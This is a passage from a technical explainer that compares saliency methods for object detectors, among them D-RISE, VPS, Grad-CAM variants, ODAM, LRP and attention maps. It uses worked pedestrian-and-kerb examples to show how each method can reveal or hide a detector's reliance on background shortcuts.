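At each insertion step, the new patch adds its own value on an otherwise black image plus its interaction with the patches already visible. Once the pedestrian is visible, the kerb adds 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 for the detector that uses mostly the pedestrian, and 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for the one where either is enough. Insertion therefore skips a redundant cue, even one that could trigger a false detection by itself.

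Adding one patch at a time also gives no guidance when both regions are needed, because every first patch scores zero. VX-CODE can instead add r patches at a time, trying all combinations, and with r = 2 it would find the pedestrian and the kerb together. Deleting one patch at a time has the same problem when either region is enough, because removing one region doesn't lower the reward, while removing both drops it from 0.8 to 0. In one photograph of a mug, Yamauchi and colleagues found that inserting single patches missed the rim and handle early on, while inserting pairs or triples found them sooner.

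Testing patches in combination takes much more computation than testing them singly. With 64 patches, the first step has 64 single patches to try but 2,016 pairs. To reduce the work, VX-CODE ranks the remaining patches by their individual effect and combines only the best 30, which leaves 435 pairs. It also stops combining once it has placed a tenth of the patches, and adds the rest singly. For r = 2 on DETR, the average time per detection fell from 768 seconds to 288 with the ranking alone, 282 with the early stop alone and 96 with both, and the faithfulness scores hardly changed. A thousand detections would still take about 27 hours. The ranking also partly undermines the reason for trying pairs, since two patches that matter only together may both fall outside the best 30.

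VX-CODE also saves computation in a way that affects the search for shortcuts more directly. When a box fills a fifth of the image or less, the method tests only patches whose centres are close to the box, within a seventh of the image's width horizontally and a seventh of its height vertically. For the pedestrian in the 1280 by 720 street image, these limits are 183 pixels to each side and 103 above and below, which leaves about 78 of the 576 patches. A traffic light 300 pixels away could never appear on the heatmap, however strongly it influenced the detector. The patches, at 53 by 30 pixels, are also wider than the pedestrian, so one patch may contain both a leg and the kerb.

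The colours in an insertion heatmap can also overstate a patch's contribution. The first patch gets a value of 1, and each later patch gets 1 minus the reward just before it is inserted. For the detector that uses mostly the pedestrian, the kerb gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and a patch of sky inserted next gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 despite adding nothing. The gains at each step, 0.2 for the kerb and 0 for the sky, describe their contributions better.

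### Why insertion finds the sea and deletion finds the surfboard

Yamauchi and colleagues ran both procedures on a surfboard that DETR had detected. Insertion highlighted the board and the sea around it, while deletion highlighted only the board. Sumiyasu and colleagues had seen the same difference when they tested a classifier on an image of a duck on the sea.

Yamauchi and colleagues explain that removing parts of the object produces the largest drops, so deletion takes them first. The sea's abundance probably matters as well. Suppose that the image consists of two patches of board and two of sea, with these rewards:

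| Visible patches | Reward |
|---|---|
| Sea only | 0.1 |
| One board patch | 0.5 |
| Two board patches | 0.6 |
| One board patch and any sea | 0.7 |
| Two board patches and any sea | 0.8 |

Insertion begins with a board patch and then adds a sea patch, because that gives a reward of 0.7, while adding the other board patch gives only 0.6. Deletion begins at a reward of 0.8. Blacking out one sea patch changes nothing while the other remains, but blacking out a board patch lowers the reward to 0.7. Blacking out the other board patch then lowers it to 0.1, so deletion removes both board patches before any sea.

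A deletion map that highlights only the object is therefore weak evidence that the detector ignores the surroundings. In this example, hiding all the sea in the full image would lower the reward from 0.8 to 0.6, but deletion never produces that image. Insertion is better for detecting reliance on the surroundings, but it shows what helps while most of the object is still hidden, so it may exaggerate their role in the complete photograph.

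Adjusting the reward can also show whether the sea helps the detector label the surfboard or locate it. Yamauchi and colleagues raised the IoU to the power 1 − α and the class similarity to the power α. With α at 0.01, the reward depended almost entirely on the box, and insertion favoured the areas near the front and rear of the surfboard. With α at 0.99, insertion favoured the rear of the board and the sea outside the box. In this photograph, the sea seems to have supported the label "surfboard" more than the position of the box. The same comparison could show whether a kerb helps the detector classify a pedestrian or place the lower edge of the box.

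### Scoring both directions at once

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, merge insertion and deletion into one search. Their method, VPS, is aimed at large detectors that accept text prompts, such as Grounding DINO. It divides the image into about 100 superpixels and ranks them greedily by

F(S) = c(S) + 1 − c(everything except S)

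where c is the highest product of IoU and target-class confidence among the proposals. The first term, the clue score, is high if the chosen regions are enough for the detection. The rest, the collaboration score, is high if the detection fails without them. Using the confidence itself also means that VPS registers a drop that leaves the proportions between classes unchanged, which D-RISE's cosine misses.

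Chen and colleagues tested the rankings by adding the top regions to a blank image (higher scores are better) and by removing them from the full image (lower scores are better). The clue score mainly improved the first result, and the collaboration score mainly improved the second. The clue score alone gave 0.537 for adding and 0.080 for removing, the collaboration score alone gave 0.363 and 0.038, and the two together gave 0.546 and 0.038.

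With the similarities from the first table as c, VPS would credit the kerb even when it is redundant. If either region is enough, F rises from 0.2 to 1.0 with the pedestrian, then to 1.8 once the kerb is added. It rises by the same amounts if both regions are needed, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the sum alone. They can be distinguished from its separate terms. The pedestrian's clue and collaboration scores are 0.8 and 0.2 if either region is enough, and 0 and 1 if both are needed.

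The published formula for the VPS heatmap loses some of this information. It sets each region's value to the previous region's value minus the size of the new region's gain. If the pedestrian starts at 0, the kerb gets −0.8, and a later patch of sky that adds nothing also gets −0.8. The kerb and the sky would have the same colour, so here too an engineer should look at the gains.

VPS can also help identify cases where the surroundings harm a detection. Chen and colleagues took objects that Grounding DINO had missed in everyday photographs and gradually revealed each image in the order of the VPS ranking. For 41 per cent of these objects, a partial image was enough for a correct detection, compared with 27 per cent for D-RISE's ranking. In those cases the detector could recognise the object, but something in the rest of the image had interfered.

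### Faster searches and what they lose

Ranking 100 regions with VPS takes 10,100 detector runs per object. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by testing fewer candidates at each step. It begins each phase by testing all the remaining regions and accepting the best. It then shortlists regions with gains close to the best, drops those with almost no gain, and leaves the others for the next phase. After that, it retests only regions near the top of the shortlist, and starts a new phase when their gains become too small.

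With 50 regions on Grounding DINO, PhaseWin cut the average number of runs from 2,549 to 537. Its score for adding regions to a blank image fell from 0.520 to 0.479, still above the 0.441 of D-RISE with 5,000 masks. On Florence-2, a detector built around a language model, the reduction was much smaller, from 2,548 runs to 2,184. Gu and colleagues show one image in which Florence-2's score rose slowly at first and then faster as regions appeared, which suggests that the regions worked mainly in combination. When that happens, early gains don't reliably show which regions the search can skip.

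Such combinations also undermine a mathematical guarantee for VPS. Chen and colleagues argue that F has diminishing returns, meaning that a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. A greedy search would then reach at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of the best possible score. Gu and colleagues proved that F can have this property only if every region adds a fixed amount whatever else is visible, in which case simply sorting the regions would be enough. This is because F(S) and F(everything except S) always sum to the same total, so diminishing returns for one imply increasing returns for the other. PhaseWin's own guarantees assume that regions fall into groups in which the first region supplies nearly all the gain, which may not hold for a real detector.

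PhaseWin's losses are also uneven. In 27,000 comparisons on image classifiers, 13 per cent of the cases accounted for 54 per cent of the full greedy search's advantage. Gu and colleagues examined three of the worst and found that the superpixels had split noisy or background evidence into fragments, which PhaseWin ranked too late. Using coarser regions removed most of the difference between the two searches. Although there were only three cases, they suggest that the faster search is least reliable when a model depends on the background. An audit for shortcuts should therefore repeat a sample of its maps with the full search and with coarser regions.

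## Making a map from gradients and internal activations

D-RISE needs thousands of detector runs for one image, and VPS needs thousands for one object. An engineer with access to the network's internals can make a map from one run and one backward pass through the layers. The backward pass computes gradients, which training also uses. The gradient of an output with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly.

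Most gradient methods combine these rates with the network's activations. A convolutional layer turns the image into a stack of coarse grids, called channels, one for each learned pattern. The activation at each position in a channel measures how strongly that pattern appears there. One channel might respond to legs and another to the edges of kerbs. Roughly, a position supports a detection if a pattern is present there and the score rises with that pattern's activation.

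### How Grad-CAM loses the position

*Grad-CAM* (2016) is the model for most of these methods. It generalises an older technique, CAM, which works only for classifiers of a certain design. Those classifiers average each channel A over the whole grid, multiply the average by a learned weight and add up the results:

Y = w₁ × mean(A₁) + w₂ × mean(A₂) + …

An average is a sum over positions, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per position, and CAM displays those contributions. Other networks have no such weights, so Grad-CAM estimates them from the gradient:

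w_k = average over all positions of ∂Y/∂A_k(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU(sum over k of w_k × A_k(i, j))

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the classifiers that CAM was designed for, the gradient of a channel is the same at every position, so averaging it over positions loses no information. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proves that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map for these classifiers.

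In a detector, the gradient depends on position because the score of one pedestrian's box comes mainly from features near that box. For example, suppose a channel that responds to people covers a 2 by 2 grid, with an activation of 4 at each of two people, A and B, and 0 in the other cells. The gradient of person A's detection score is 1 at A and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over the four cells to get 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25, then multiplies every activation by 0.25, which gives 1 at both A and B.

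| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Activation × gradient in each cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Person B | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pavement (two cells) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM marks both people equally, although person B has no effect on the score. Multiplying cell by cell marks only person A.

The same fault can mislead a search for shortcuts. A kerb channel is active along every kerb in the image, so if the kerb at the pedestrian's feet raises the score, Grad-CAM also marks the one across the road. The fault can also hide a cue. If the gradient is 1 at the near kerb and −1 at the far one, the average is zero and both disappear from the map. In an example from Draelos and Carin, Grad-CAM suggests that a classifier used only the plant in an image of a potted plant, but multiplying gradients by activations position by position shows that it also used other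 parts of the image.

*Grad-CAM++* (2017) replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted combination of the positive ones, partly to handle several objects of the same class better. It still uses one weight per channel, so its map can mark every person in a picture. That is reasonable for explaining why a classifier chose "person", but not for explaining why a detector drew one particular box.

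Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM multiplies gradients by activations cell by cell, as in the last column, and sums the products over channels. They prove that the resulting map shows exactly what each position contributed to the score if only one fully connected layer follows the chosen channels. In that case the score is a constant plus a sum of weights times activations, and the gradients are the weights, so the map shows the terms of that sum. A detector usually has several layers between its main features and its output, with nonlinear steps between them, so the proof does not apply.

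### What the gradient measures when cues overlap

Beyond that simple case, activation times gradient only approximates the effect of removing a feature. The three detectors from the previous section show where this matters. If the strengths of the pedestrian (p) and the kerb (k) each vary from 0 to 1, and the score changes smoothly between the four values already given, the detector that uses mostly the pedestrian has a score of 0.6p + 0.1k + 0.1pk. When both cues are fully present, the gradient is 0.7 for the pedestrian and 0.2 for the kerb.

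| What the detector uses | Pedestrian, activation × gradient | Kerb, activation × gradient | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the pedestrian | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 and 0.15 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Both are needed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

In this example, the gradient gives the same result as hiding one region at a time in the full image. It distinguishes the last two detectors, which Shapley values can't do, but it leaves the map blank when either cue is enough for a detection, so a kerb that could trigger a false detection by itself would go unnoticed.

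A gradient also describes only how the score responds to very small changes in the image. In a real network, the score can barely respond to such changes and still drop sharply when the kerb is removed entirely. A dark kerb on a gradient map is therefore weak evidence that the detector doesn't need it.

### ODAM

Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, adapted the cell-by-cell product to detectors. For one detection, they pick an output Y, such as its class score, and compute

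H = ReLU(sum over k of Φ(∂Y/∂A_k) ∘ A_k)

where ∘ means multiplication cell by cell and Φ is a smoothing step. Raw gradients are noisy, so Φ blurs each channel's gradient with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped weighting whose width depends on the size of the detected object in the feature grid. The amount of blur places ODAM somewhere between the two methods in the first table. With no blur it is HiResCAM followed by ReLU, and with a uniform blur over the whole grid it would be Grad-CAM.

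Blurring also moves some of the gradient onto neighbouring cells. If the blur gives person B's cell a gradient of 0.2, that person gets a score of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 despite not influencing the detection. Zhao and Chan observed that their maps could leak onto neighbouring people in crowds. The blur may explain part of this, but the detector may also have used the neighbours. Repeating the map with a narrower blur would help separate the two effects.

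Ten people tested how well the maps identify an object. For each method, they viewed maps for 150 crowd images and drew a box around the person they thought the detector had found. They were right 14 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM, 19 per cent with Grad-CAM++, 61 per cent with D-RISE and 94 per cent with ODAM. D-RISE was at a disadvantage because the dataset has only one class. The test also measures only whether people can tell which object a map belongs to, so a map that just filled in the predicted box would do well without showing what the detector relied on.

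ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds per detection on FCOS, a one-stage detector, while D-RISE with 5,000 masks takes about 3 minutes per image. The gap was smaller on five transformer detectors, where *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) measured 0.17 to 0.25 seconds per object for ODAM and 18 to 56 seconds for D-RISE with 2,000 masks. In those tests, ODAM's gradients had to travel back to the last stage of the backbone, the part of the network that extracts general features. D-RISE can also share its detector runs among all the objects in an image. Even at 0.25 seconds each, ODAM can map a thousand detections in about four minutes, so an engineer can cover a whole test set instead of a few chosen images.

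### Separate maps for the label and each edge of the box

Y can be any output that has a gradient, including each of the four numbers that define the box. An engineer can therefore make five maps for the pedestrian, one for the class score and one for each edge of the box. Zhao and Chan found that, for objects FCOS detected well, the class map usually covered the middle of the object and the edge maps covered its outer parts.

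Edge maps can reveal surroundings that a class map leaves out. In one photograph, a detector misplaced the right edge of a surfboard's box, and the maps for that edge traced the errors to a person's leg and the sea horizon. Class maps exposed a different mistake in a picture of a man repairing a wheel near two parked motorcycles, where the detector found the man but also reported a motorcycle on top of him, apparently by combining features of the two real ones.

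The sign of the gradient matters when explaining a box edge. FCOS predicts the distance from a central point to each edge, so features with a positive gradient push the edge outwards. ODAM's ReLU keeps only these, so features that hold the edge back appear only if the engineer reverses the gradient or omits the ReLU. For example, if the kerb stops the lower edge of the pedestrian's box from extending into the road, the standard map won't show the kerb's influence. Ten people surveyed ranked the map of outward-pushing features best on average as an explanation of the box, but looking at both signs is safer for finding shortcuts.

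Zhao and Chan also merge the five maps by taking the highest value at each position. The merged map is a useful overview, but it doesn't show whether the kerb affected the label or the box, so the separate maps are worth keeping.

### Restoring position with a space map or a Gaussian

Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM, or SSGrad-CAM, keeps Grad-CAM's average weight and multiplies the result by a second grid, the space map. Yamauchi (2024), in *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++*, defines it for each channel as the absolute gradient at a position divided by the largest absolute gradient in that channel:

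S_k = |∂Y/∂A_k| ÷ max |∂Y/∂A_k|

map = ReLU(sum over k of w_k × A_k ∘ S_k)

In the example with two people, the space map is 1 at person A and 0 at person B, so only person A remains. But the space map uses the absolute value of the gradient, which discards its sign. If the gradient at person B were −0.5, the average weight would be 0.125 and the space map at person B would be 0.5, giving person B a score of 4 × 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.25. The final map would then show person B as supporting the detection, even though person B weakens it. The cell-by-cell product gives −2 at person B, which ReLU sets to zero.

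Averaging also favours patterns that cover a large area. Suppose one channel has a gradient of 1 in a single cell of a 10 by 10 grid, another has a gradient of 1 in 25 cells, and both have a gradient of zero elsewhere. Their weights are 0.01 and 0.25, so the small pattern looks 25 times weaker per cell at equal activation. SSGrad-CAM++ reduces this effect by weighting positive gradients as Grad-CAM++ does. In Yamauchi's picture of a teddy bear, SSGrad-CAM highlighted small regions near the nose, while SSGrad-CAM++ also highlighted the eyes and ears. SSGrad-CAM might understate cues such as a narrow shadow or road marking.

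Yamauchi derives these weights using a mask that is 1 in the region belonging to the detection and 0 elsewhere. At the last layer of the backbone, that region is the area that a two-stage detector crops for the proposal, because the detector computes the class score only from the features in that area. For the same reason, every gradient map made at that layer has zero gradient outside the crop, and any brightness there comes from blurring or from enlarging the grid to the size of the image. The kerb may still have influenced the features inside the crop through their receptive fields, but the map would show that influence at the pedestrian's feet. A map from this layer that stays inside the box therefore does not show that the detector ignores the surroundings.

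*G-CAME* restores positional information more strongly. In the last layers of a one-stage detector, the class score of a box comes from a single cell, and the gradient shows which one. G-CAME weights the channels much as Grad-CAM does, then multiplies each by a Gaussian that equals 1 at that cell and falls towards 0 with distance from it. On the one-stage detector YOLOX, this takes about half a second per object.

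The Gaussian can erase the cues that a search for shortcuts is meant to find. Suppose its standard deviation is 50 pixels in the street image. A kerb at the pedestrian's feet, 50 pixels below the centre of the box, then keeps 61 per cent of its score. A cue 100 pixels away keeps 14 per cent, and a traffic light 300 pixels away keeps less than a ten-millionth. The width depends on the average gradient and the scale of the feature grid, not on any measurement of how far away a cue can influence the detector. G-CAME's maps had 67 per cent of their total inside the box, against 18 per cent for D-RISE, and the paper presents this as a reduction in noise. But the Gaussian would raise that share even for a detector that depended heavily on a distant cue.

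The method's treatment of negative weights is also worth checking before use. The published formula groups the channels with negative weights and subtracts their weighted sum. If the weights keep their minus signs, a pattern that lowers the score is counted as evidence for the detection.

### Tracing relevance back to the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. If unit i contributed z_ij to the input of unit j, and those contributions add up to z_j, then i receives the share

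R(i from j) = (z_ij ÷ z_j) × R_j

and its relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from all the units it feeds. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 2 received 3 from a person feature and 1 from a kerb feature. The person feature gets 1.5 and the kerb feature 0.5, so the total stays the same.

To explain one box, Dreyer and colleagues start with its class score and set the output relevance of every other box and class to zero. They propagate relevance back to the pixels, so the map can extend beyond the crop of a two-stage detector. Computing the map takes seconds rather than the minutes needed for masking methods.

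The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the two features had contributed 3 and −2.9, the total would be 0.1, and a relevance of 2 would split into 60 and −58. Several variants exist to prevent this. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator, LRP-γ favours positive contributions, and LRP-z⁺ counts only positive contributions. LRP-z⁺ gives stable maps but can't show a cue that lowered the score. Dreyer and colleagues found that LRP-ε was often among the most faithful variants but also among the noisiest, and that LRP-γ was usually a good compromise.

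### Splitting the map by internal feature

L-CRP, the method with which Dreyer and colleagues traced a frisbee detection to dog features, can help to show which feature lies behind a bright strip along the kerb. It works as follows:

1. Run LRP backwards from the chosen box to an intermediate layer, and add up the relevance of each channel there.
2. Pick a channel with high relevance and set the relevance of all the others to zero.
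3. Continue backwards to the pixels, which gives a heatmap for that channel alone.
4. Find other images in which the same channel was highly relevant, crop out the regions it used, and compare them to work out what it responds to.

Relevance matters because a channel can be active without affecting the detection. In a photograph of several giraffes, a channel for their skin pattern was active on all of them, but its L-CRP heatmap marked the giraffe whose box was being explained. For the kerb, an engineer might find that most of the relevance in the strip passes through a channel whose other examples are all shadows, some of them on grass, and would then have a reason to investigate shadows before kerbs.

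In the fourth step, a person still has to judge what each channel represents, and a channel may represent more than one thing. Dreyer and colleagues found one that responded to waves around boats, but also to folds in blankets and to birds' feathers. They therefore examine channels separately for each class and score how much each channel draws on the background. Treating each channel as one concept is also a simplification, because a network may spread a concept over several channels.

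Inspecting the channels also takes work. With LRP-γ, accounting for four-fifths of the relevance took an average of 18 per cent of the channels in YOLOv6 and 42 per cent in YOLOv5. In a 512-channel layer, 18 per cent is about 90 channels to inspect. An engineer can shorten the list by starting with the channels whose heatmaps lie mostly outside the box.

### Attention in transformer detectors

Transformer detectors seem to produce a saliency map without extra computation. In DETR, each object query gathers information from the image through cross-attention, which gives every position in the feature grid a weight and takes the weighted average of the features. The weights add up to 1. Laid out as a grid, they look like a saliency map for that query's box.

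Attention shows where a query gathered information, but later layers may not use all of it. Zhao and Chan compared ODAM with the attention inside DETR's encoder, which exchanges information between positions before the queries read the features. For a remote control lying on a bed, the attention covered the surrounding bed more than ODAM's class map did. They conclude that DETR did not use all the context it attended to. This is plausible, but ODAM can also miss context, so the comparison doesn't settle how much DETR used. The encoder can also hide the use of context, because the features at the pedestrian's position may already contain information from the kerb when a query reads them.

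EIVE, the method of Xiang and colleagues, builds its maps from cross-attention. It finds the query whose final prediction best matches the object in class and position, then follows that query through the decoder, the part of the network that turns queries into boxes. The standard setting gives six attention maps, one per decoder layer, and EIVE weights each by how well that layer's prediction matches the object. It combines the six maps by taking the square root of the product of their arithmetic and geometric means. The method needs no gradients and took 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per object on everyday photographs.

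The geometric mean penalises regions that receive attention in only some layers. Suppose two layers have equal weight, and the pedestrian scores 0.5 in both while the kerb scores 0.3 in one and 0.003 in the other. The kerb's arithmetic mean is 0.15, about 30 per cent of the pedestrian's. Its geometric mean is 0.03, and EIVE's combined score is about 0.07, or 13 per cent of the pedestrian's. Yet attention to the kerb in one layer may have been enough to change the detection.

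Xiang and colleagues measured the effect of this step on street scenes with Deformable DETR, a faster variant of DETR. When they averaged the layers, 62 per cent of the map lay inside the object's box, compared with 86 per cent with the full method, although the detector and its attention were the same. They regard suppressing the background as an improvement, and it is one for telling objects apart. But when they investigated why DETR had labelled some people as beds, they looked at the last layer's attention directly, without combining layers, and found that it spread over quilts, pillows and wooden boards. An engineer looking for shortcuts should likewise keep the maps from the separate layers.

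### Choosing the layer and the output

For a gradient method, the choice of layer determines how fine the map can be and how far it can extend. The last stage of a standard ResNet backbone has one cell for every 32 by 32 pixels. In the street image, the pedestrian covers little more than one cell across and three down, so the feet and the kerb may share a cell. A layer with one cell for every 8 by 8 pixels has five cells across the pedestrian and about twelve down. Enlarging a coarse map to the size of the photograph makes it look smooth but adds no detail.

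Zhao and Chan compared layers in FCOS and Faster R-CNN and found that later layers gave smoother and more concentrated maps. That concentration can be misleading, because a cell in a late layer combines information from a wide area of the image, and the map assigns all of it to that cell. Maps from earlier layers keep influences closer to where they arose in the image but are noisier. Methods that carry the gradient all the way to the pixels, such as guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, keep influences closest to their source and produce the most noise.

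The differences can be large. Zhao and Chan made ODAM maps for FCOS from the feature pyramid, a set of grids that follows the backbone. On everyday photographs, 73 per cent of the maps' total saliency fell inside the object's box. Xiang and colleagues used the last stage of the backbone in five transformer detectors and got 26 to 35 per cent. Because they used different detectors and selected objects by looser criteria, the gap can't be attributed entirely to the layer, but it can't be attributed entirely to the detectors either.

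The map also depends on which output it explains. If a detector's confidence is the product of an objectness score and a class probability, a kerb may raise the objectness score without changing the class probability. A map of the class probability would then miss a cue that determines whether the box appears. If the network converts raw class scores into probabilities that must add up to 1, a cue can also raise the probability of "pedestrian" by lowering the raw score for "cyclist", and a map of the raw pedestrian score would not show that. For a missed object, an engineer can sometimes map a proposal that fell below the confidence threshold, if the detector produced one in the right place. A report should state which layer and output the map used, how much it was smoothed and how negative values were handled.

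### Training a detector to give tidier maps

Zhao and Chan also changed the detector itself. Their training scheme, Odam-Train, adds two penalties to the usual ones. One applies when proposals for the same object have different ODAM maps, and the other when proposals for different objects have similar maps. For two objects with maps H₁ and H₂, the second penalty is

−log(1 − cos(H₁, H₂))

where the cosine is 1 for maps with identical proportions and 0 for maps that don't overlap.

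The penalty discourages maps that highlight the same surroundings for two objects. Suppose two pedestrians stand at the same kerb, and each map gives 1 to its own pedestrian, 0 to the other and 0.5 to the kerb. The cosine similarity of the maps is 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2, and the penalty is 0.22. If both maps instead give the kerb 0, the penalty falls to zero. Training therefore favours maps that leave out the kerb, even if the kerb was useful.

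On everyday photographs, Odam-Train raised the share of the map inside the box from 73 to 80 per cent. On crowds, it hardly changed the detectors' accuracy. But it made the maps slightly less faithful. When Zhao and Chan restored the parts of an image in the order the map ranked them, the score for how quickly the detection returned fell from 50.3 to 46.7. They describe a trade-off, "since high object discrimination implies not using context information", and leave managing it to future work.

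Xiang and colleagues similarly penalise attention far from the object's box in transformer detectors. In one test on dark photographs, the share of the map inside the box rose from 60 to 93 per cent, and average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, rose from 33.6 to 35.1 per cent. The detector may have stopped using distractions in the background, or that information may now reach the query by another route, since the encoder can carry it into the box before the penalised attention takes place.

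For a detector trained in either way, a concentrated map is partly the result of a training target, so it is no longer independent evidence about reliance. An engineer could compare the detector with a version trained without the penalty by changing the surroundings of the same pedestrians and counting how many each version misses. If both miss the same number, the training has changed the maps but not the reliance.

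## Measuring how much of a map lies outside the object

An engineer can't judge a thousand heatmaps by eye, and two people may disagree about how bright a background area such as the kerb is on the same map. With a numerical measure of how much of a map lies outside the object, engineers can compare detectors and find the classes and images that need a closer look. Researchers use several such measures, which can give very different results for the same map.

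### The peak and the total

The pointing game checks whether the highest point of a map lies inside the object. Over a set of maps,

pointing score = maps with their highest point inside the object ÷ all maps

The score uses only one pixel per map, so a map that reaches 0.65 on the pedestrian and 0.64 on the kerb still counts as a full hit.

The energy share uses the whole map. For any region R,

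energy share of R = sum of the scores in R ÷ sum of all the scores

The two measures can seem to conflict. Yamauchi and colleagues scored D-RISE maps for 1,000 DETR detections in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The highest point lay inside the object's box in 88.9 per cent of the maps, but on average the box held only 13 per cent of the map's energy. Taken alone, the energy share suggests that DETR gets most of its evidence from the surroundings.

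### Comparing the share with the area

That reading overlooks how small most objects are. The pedestrian's box covers 0.43 per cent of the street image, so a completely flat map, which says nothing about the detector, would have 99.6 per cent of its energy outside the box. If the box held 13 per cent of the pedestrian's map, that would be about 30 times its share in a flat map. (Objects in COCO usually fill more of the image, so the ratio for them would be lower.)

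A single figure for everything outside the box also combines energy on the kerb at the pedestrian's feet with noise in the sky. Measuring a ring around the box separately distinguishes the two. An area of 80 by 200 pixels centred on the pedestrian, minus the box, covers 1.3 per cent of the image. Suppose this ring holds 6.5 per cent of the map's energy.

| Region | Share of the image | Share of the map | Map share ÷ image share |
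|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.43% | 13% | 30 |
| Ring | 1.30% | 6.5% | 5 |
| Rest of the image | 98.26% | 80.5% | 0.8 |

Most of the energy lies far from the pedestrian, but it is less dense there than it would be in a flat map. Energy in the ring around the pedestrian's box is about six times as dense as in the rest of the image. Blur from the pedestrian alone could have caused this, because the ring extends only 20 pixels to each side and a D-RISE cell is 80 pixels wide. Such blur would brighten the left and right of the ring about equally, whereas a kerb may lie on only one side. A second ring that starts a full cell away from the box provides another check.

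Zhao and Chan measure how far a map spreads from its highest point, relative to the object's size. They average every pixel's squared distance from that point, weighted by the pixel's score, then take the square root and divide by half the diagonal of the box. For the detector FCOS on COCO, the result was 1.36 with ODAM and 5.17 with D-RISE. For the pedestrian, whose box has a half-diagonal of 54 pixels, these values would mean typical distances of 73 and 278 pixels. The kerb lies within the smaller distance, so even a compact map can include it.

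Some of the energy outside the box may fall on other people. Zhao and Chan's object discrimination index divides the energy inside the boxes of all other objects by the energy inside the boxes of all objects, including the target. It was 35 per cent for ODAM and 71 per cent for D-RISE. The index leaves out the background, so it can't detect energy on a kerb, but it shows how well a map separates one pedestrian from the others. A search for shortcuts should measure the energy on other pedestrians separately from the energy on the street.

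### Baselines, noise and thresholds

An energy share makes sense only if a score of zero means no influence. Raw D-RISE maps don't meet this condition because they have a positive offset. The visible-minus-hidden difference removes the offset but leaves noise, which adds up over a large image.

Suppose the corrected score is 0.65 throughout the pedestrian's box and nothing else affects the detector. With 5,000 masks, chance errors of about 0.01 remain in the other 917,600 pixels. About half are negative. If the engineer sets those to zero, the errors still average 0.004 across the background and add up to about 3,700, compared with 2,600 for the pedestrian. The box would then hold only 42 per cent of the energy, rather than all of it.

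Setting every score below 0.03 to zero would raise the box's share above 98 per cent, but it would also erase a real cue with a score of 0.02. Another option is to keep the negative values and compare each region's average score, since positive and negative errors then largely cancel.

The best threshold also differs between methods. Zhao and Chan kept the part of each map above a threshold and computed its IoU with the object's outline. ODAM's highest IoU was 0.42, at a threshold of 0.1, and D-RISE's was 0.25, at a threshold of 0.7. Averaged over all thresholds, their IoUs were nearly equal, at 0.163 for ODAM and 0.157 for D-RISE. Yet ODAM's energy share on the same images was 73.1 per cent, against 17.4 per cent for D-RISE. The offset in raw D-RISE maps probably explains much of that difference, because the energy share includes the offset, while a high threshold removes it.

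### Boxes, masks and object size

A box includes some background, so a mask that follows the object's outline gives a stricter measure. In Zhao and Chan's tests, ODAM's energy share fell from 73.1 per cent with boxes to 57.1 per cent with masks. The 16-point difference is energy inside the box but off the object. For the pedestrian, that energy could fall on the pavement or a shadow between the legs, which an engineer looking for shortcuts would want to count as surroundings. It could also result from blur in the map, so both figures are worth reporting when masks are available.

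Blur from a coarse feature grid limits the share of a map's energy that can fall inside a small object's box. In a map made with cells of 32 by 32 pixels, the pedestrian's box touches at least two columns and four rows, or 8,192 pixels. If the influence is spread evenly over those cells, the box holds at most 49 per cent of the energy, even when the detector uses only the pedestrian. Under the same assumption, a car's box of 200 by 150 pixels could hold up to 84 per cent. A lower energy share for pedestrians than for cars is therefore weak evidence that the detector uses more context for pedestrians.

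Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, correct for area in another way. They studied image classifiers that cut each picture into 196 patches and process them as a sequence. Their method removes one patch at a time and records how much the confidence in the correct class falls. It then compares the patches outside the object's box with those inside:

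average ratio = average fall outside ÷ average fall inside

maximum ratio = largest fall outside ÷ largest fall inside

The maximum ratio is better for finding a small, strong cue. Suppose a traffic light covering 400 pixels of the street image has the same score as the pedestrian and everything else scores zero. The maximum ratio is 1, which shows that something outside the object is as influential as the object. The average ratio is only 0.0004, because it includes more than 900,000 pixels of empty background. The energy share of the box is 91 per cent, which also does little to reveal the cue.

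Neither ratio removes the effect of object size. For a classifier trained with labels, on images that all the tested models classified correctly, the maximum ratio fell from 0.88 for the smallest objects to 0.51 for the largest, while the average ratio rose from 0.37 to 0.64. A smaller box leaves more patches outside, which raises the chance that one of them has a high value but also lowers their average. Small objects may also need more context, and these figures can't separate the two explanations. Comparing objects of similar size avoids most of the problem.

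High ratios can also come from the labels. "Space bar" was among the three classes with the highest maximum ratios in all three models. Its pictures look almost the same as those of typewriter keyboards, but its box covers only one key, so the rest of the keyboard counts as background. An engineer who finds a high ratio for a class should check how people drew its boxes before suspecting the model.

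### How much the method changes the number

The DETR figures below come from Yamauchi and colleagues, and the FCOS figures come from Zhao and Chan. CrowdHuman is a collection of crowd scenes in which people are the only class.

| Method | Detector and images | Highest point in box | Energy share of box |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | DETR, COCO | 88.9% | 13.0% |
| ODAM | DETR, COCO | 60.2% | 31.5% |
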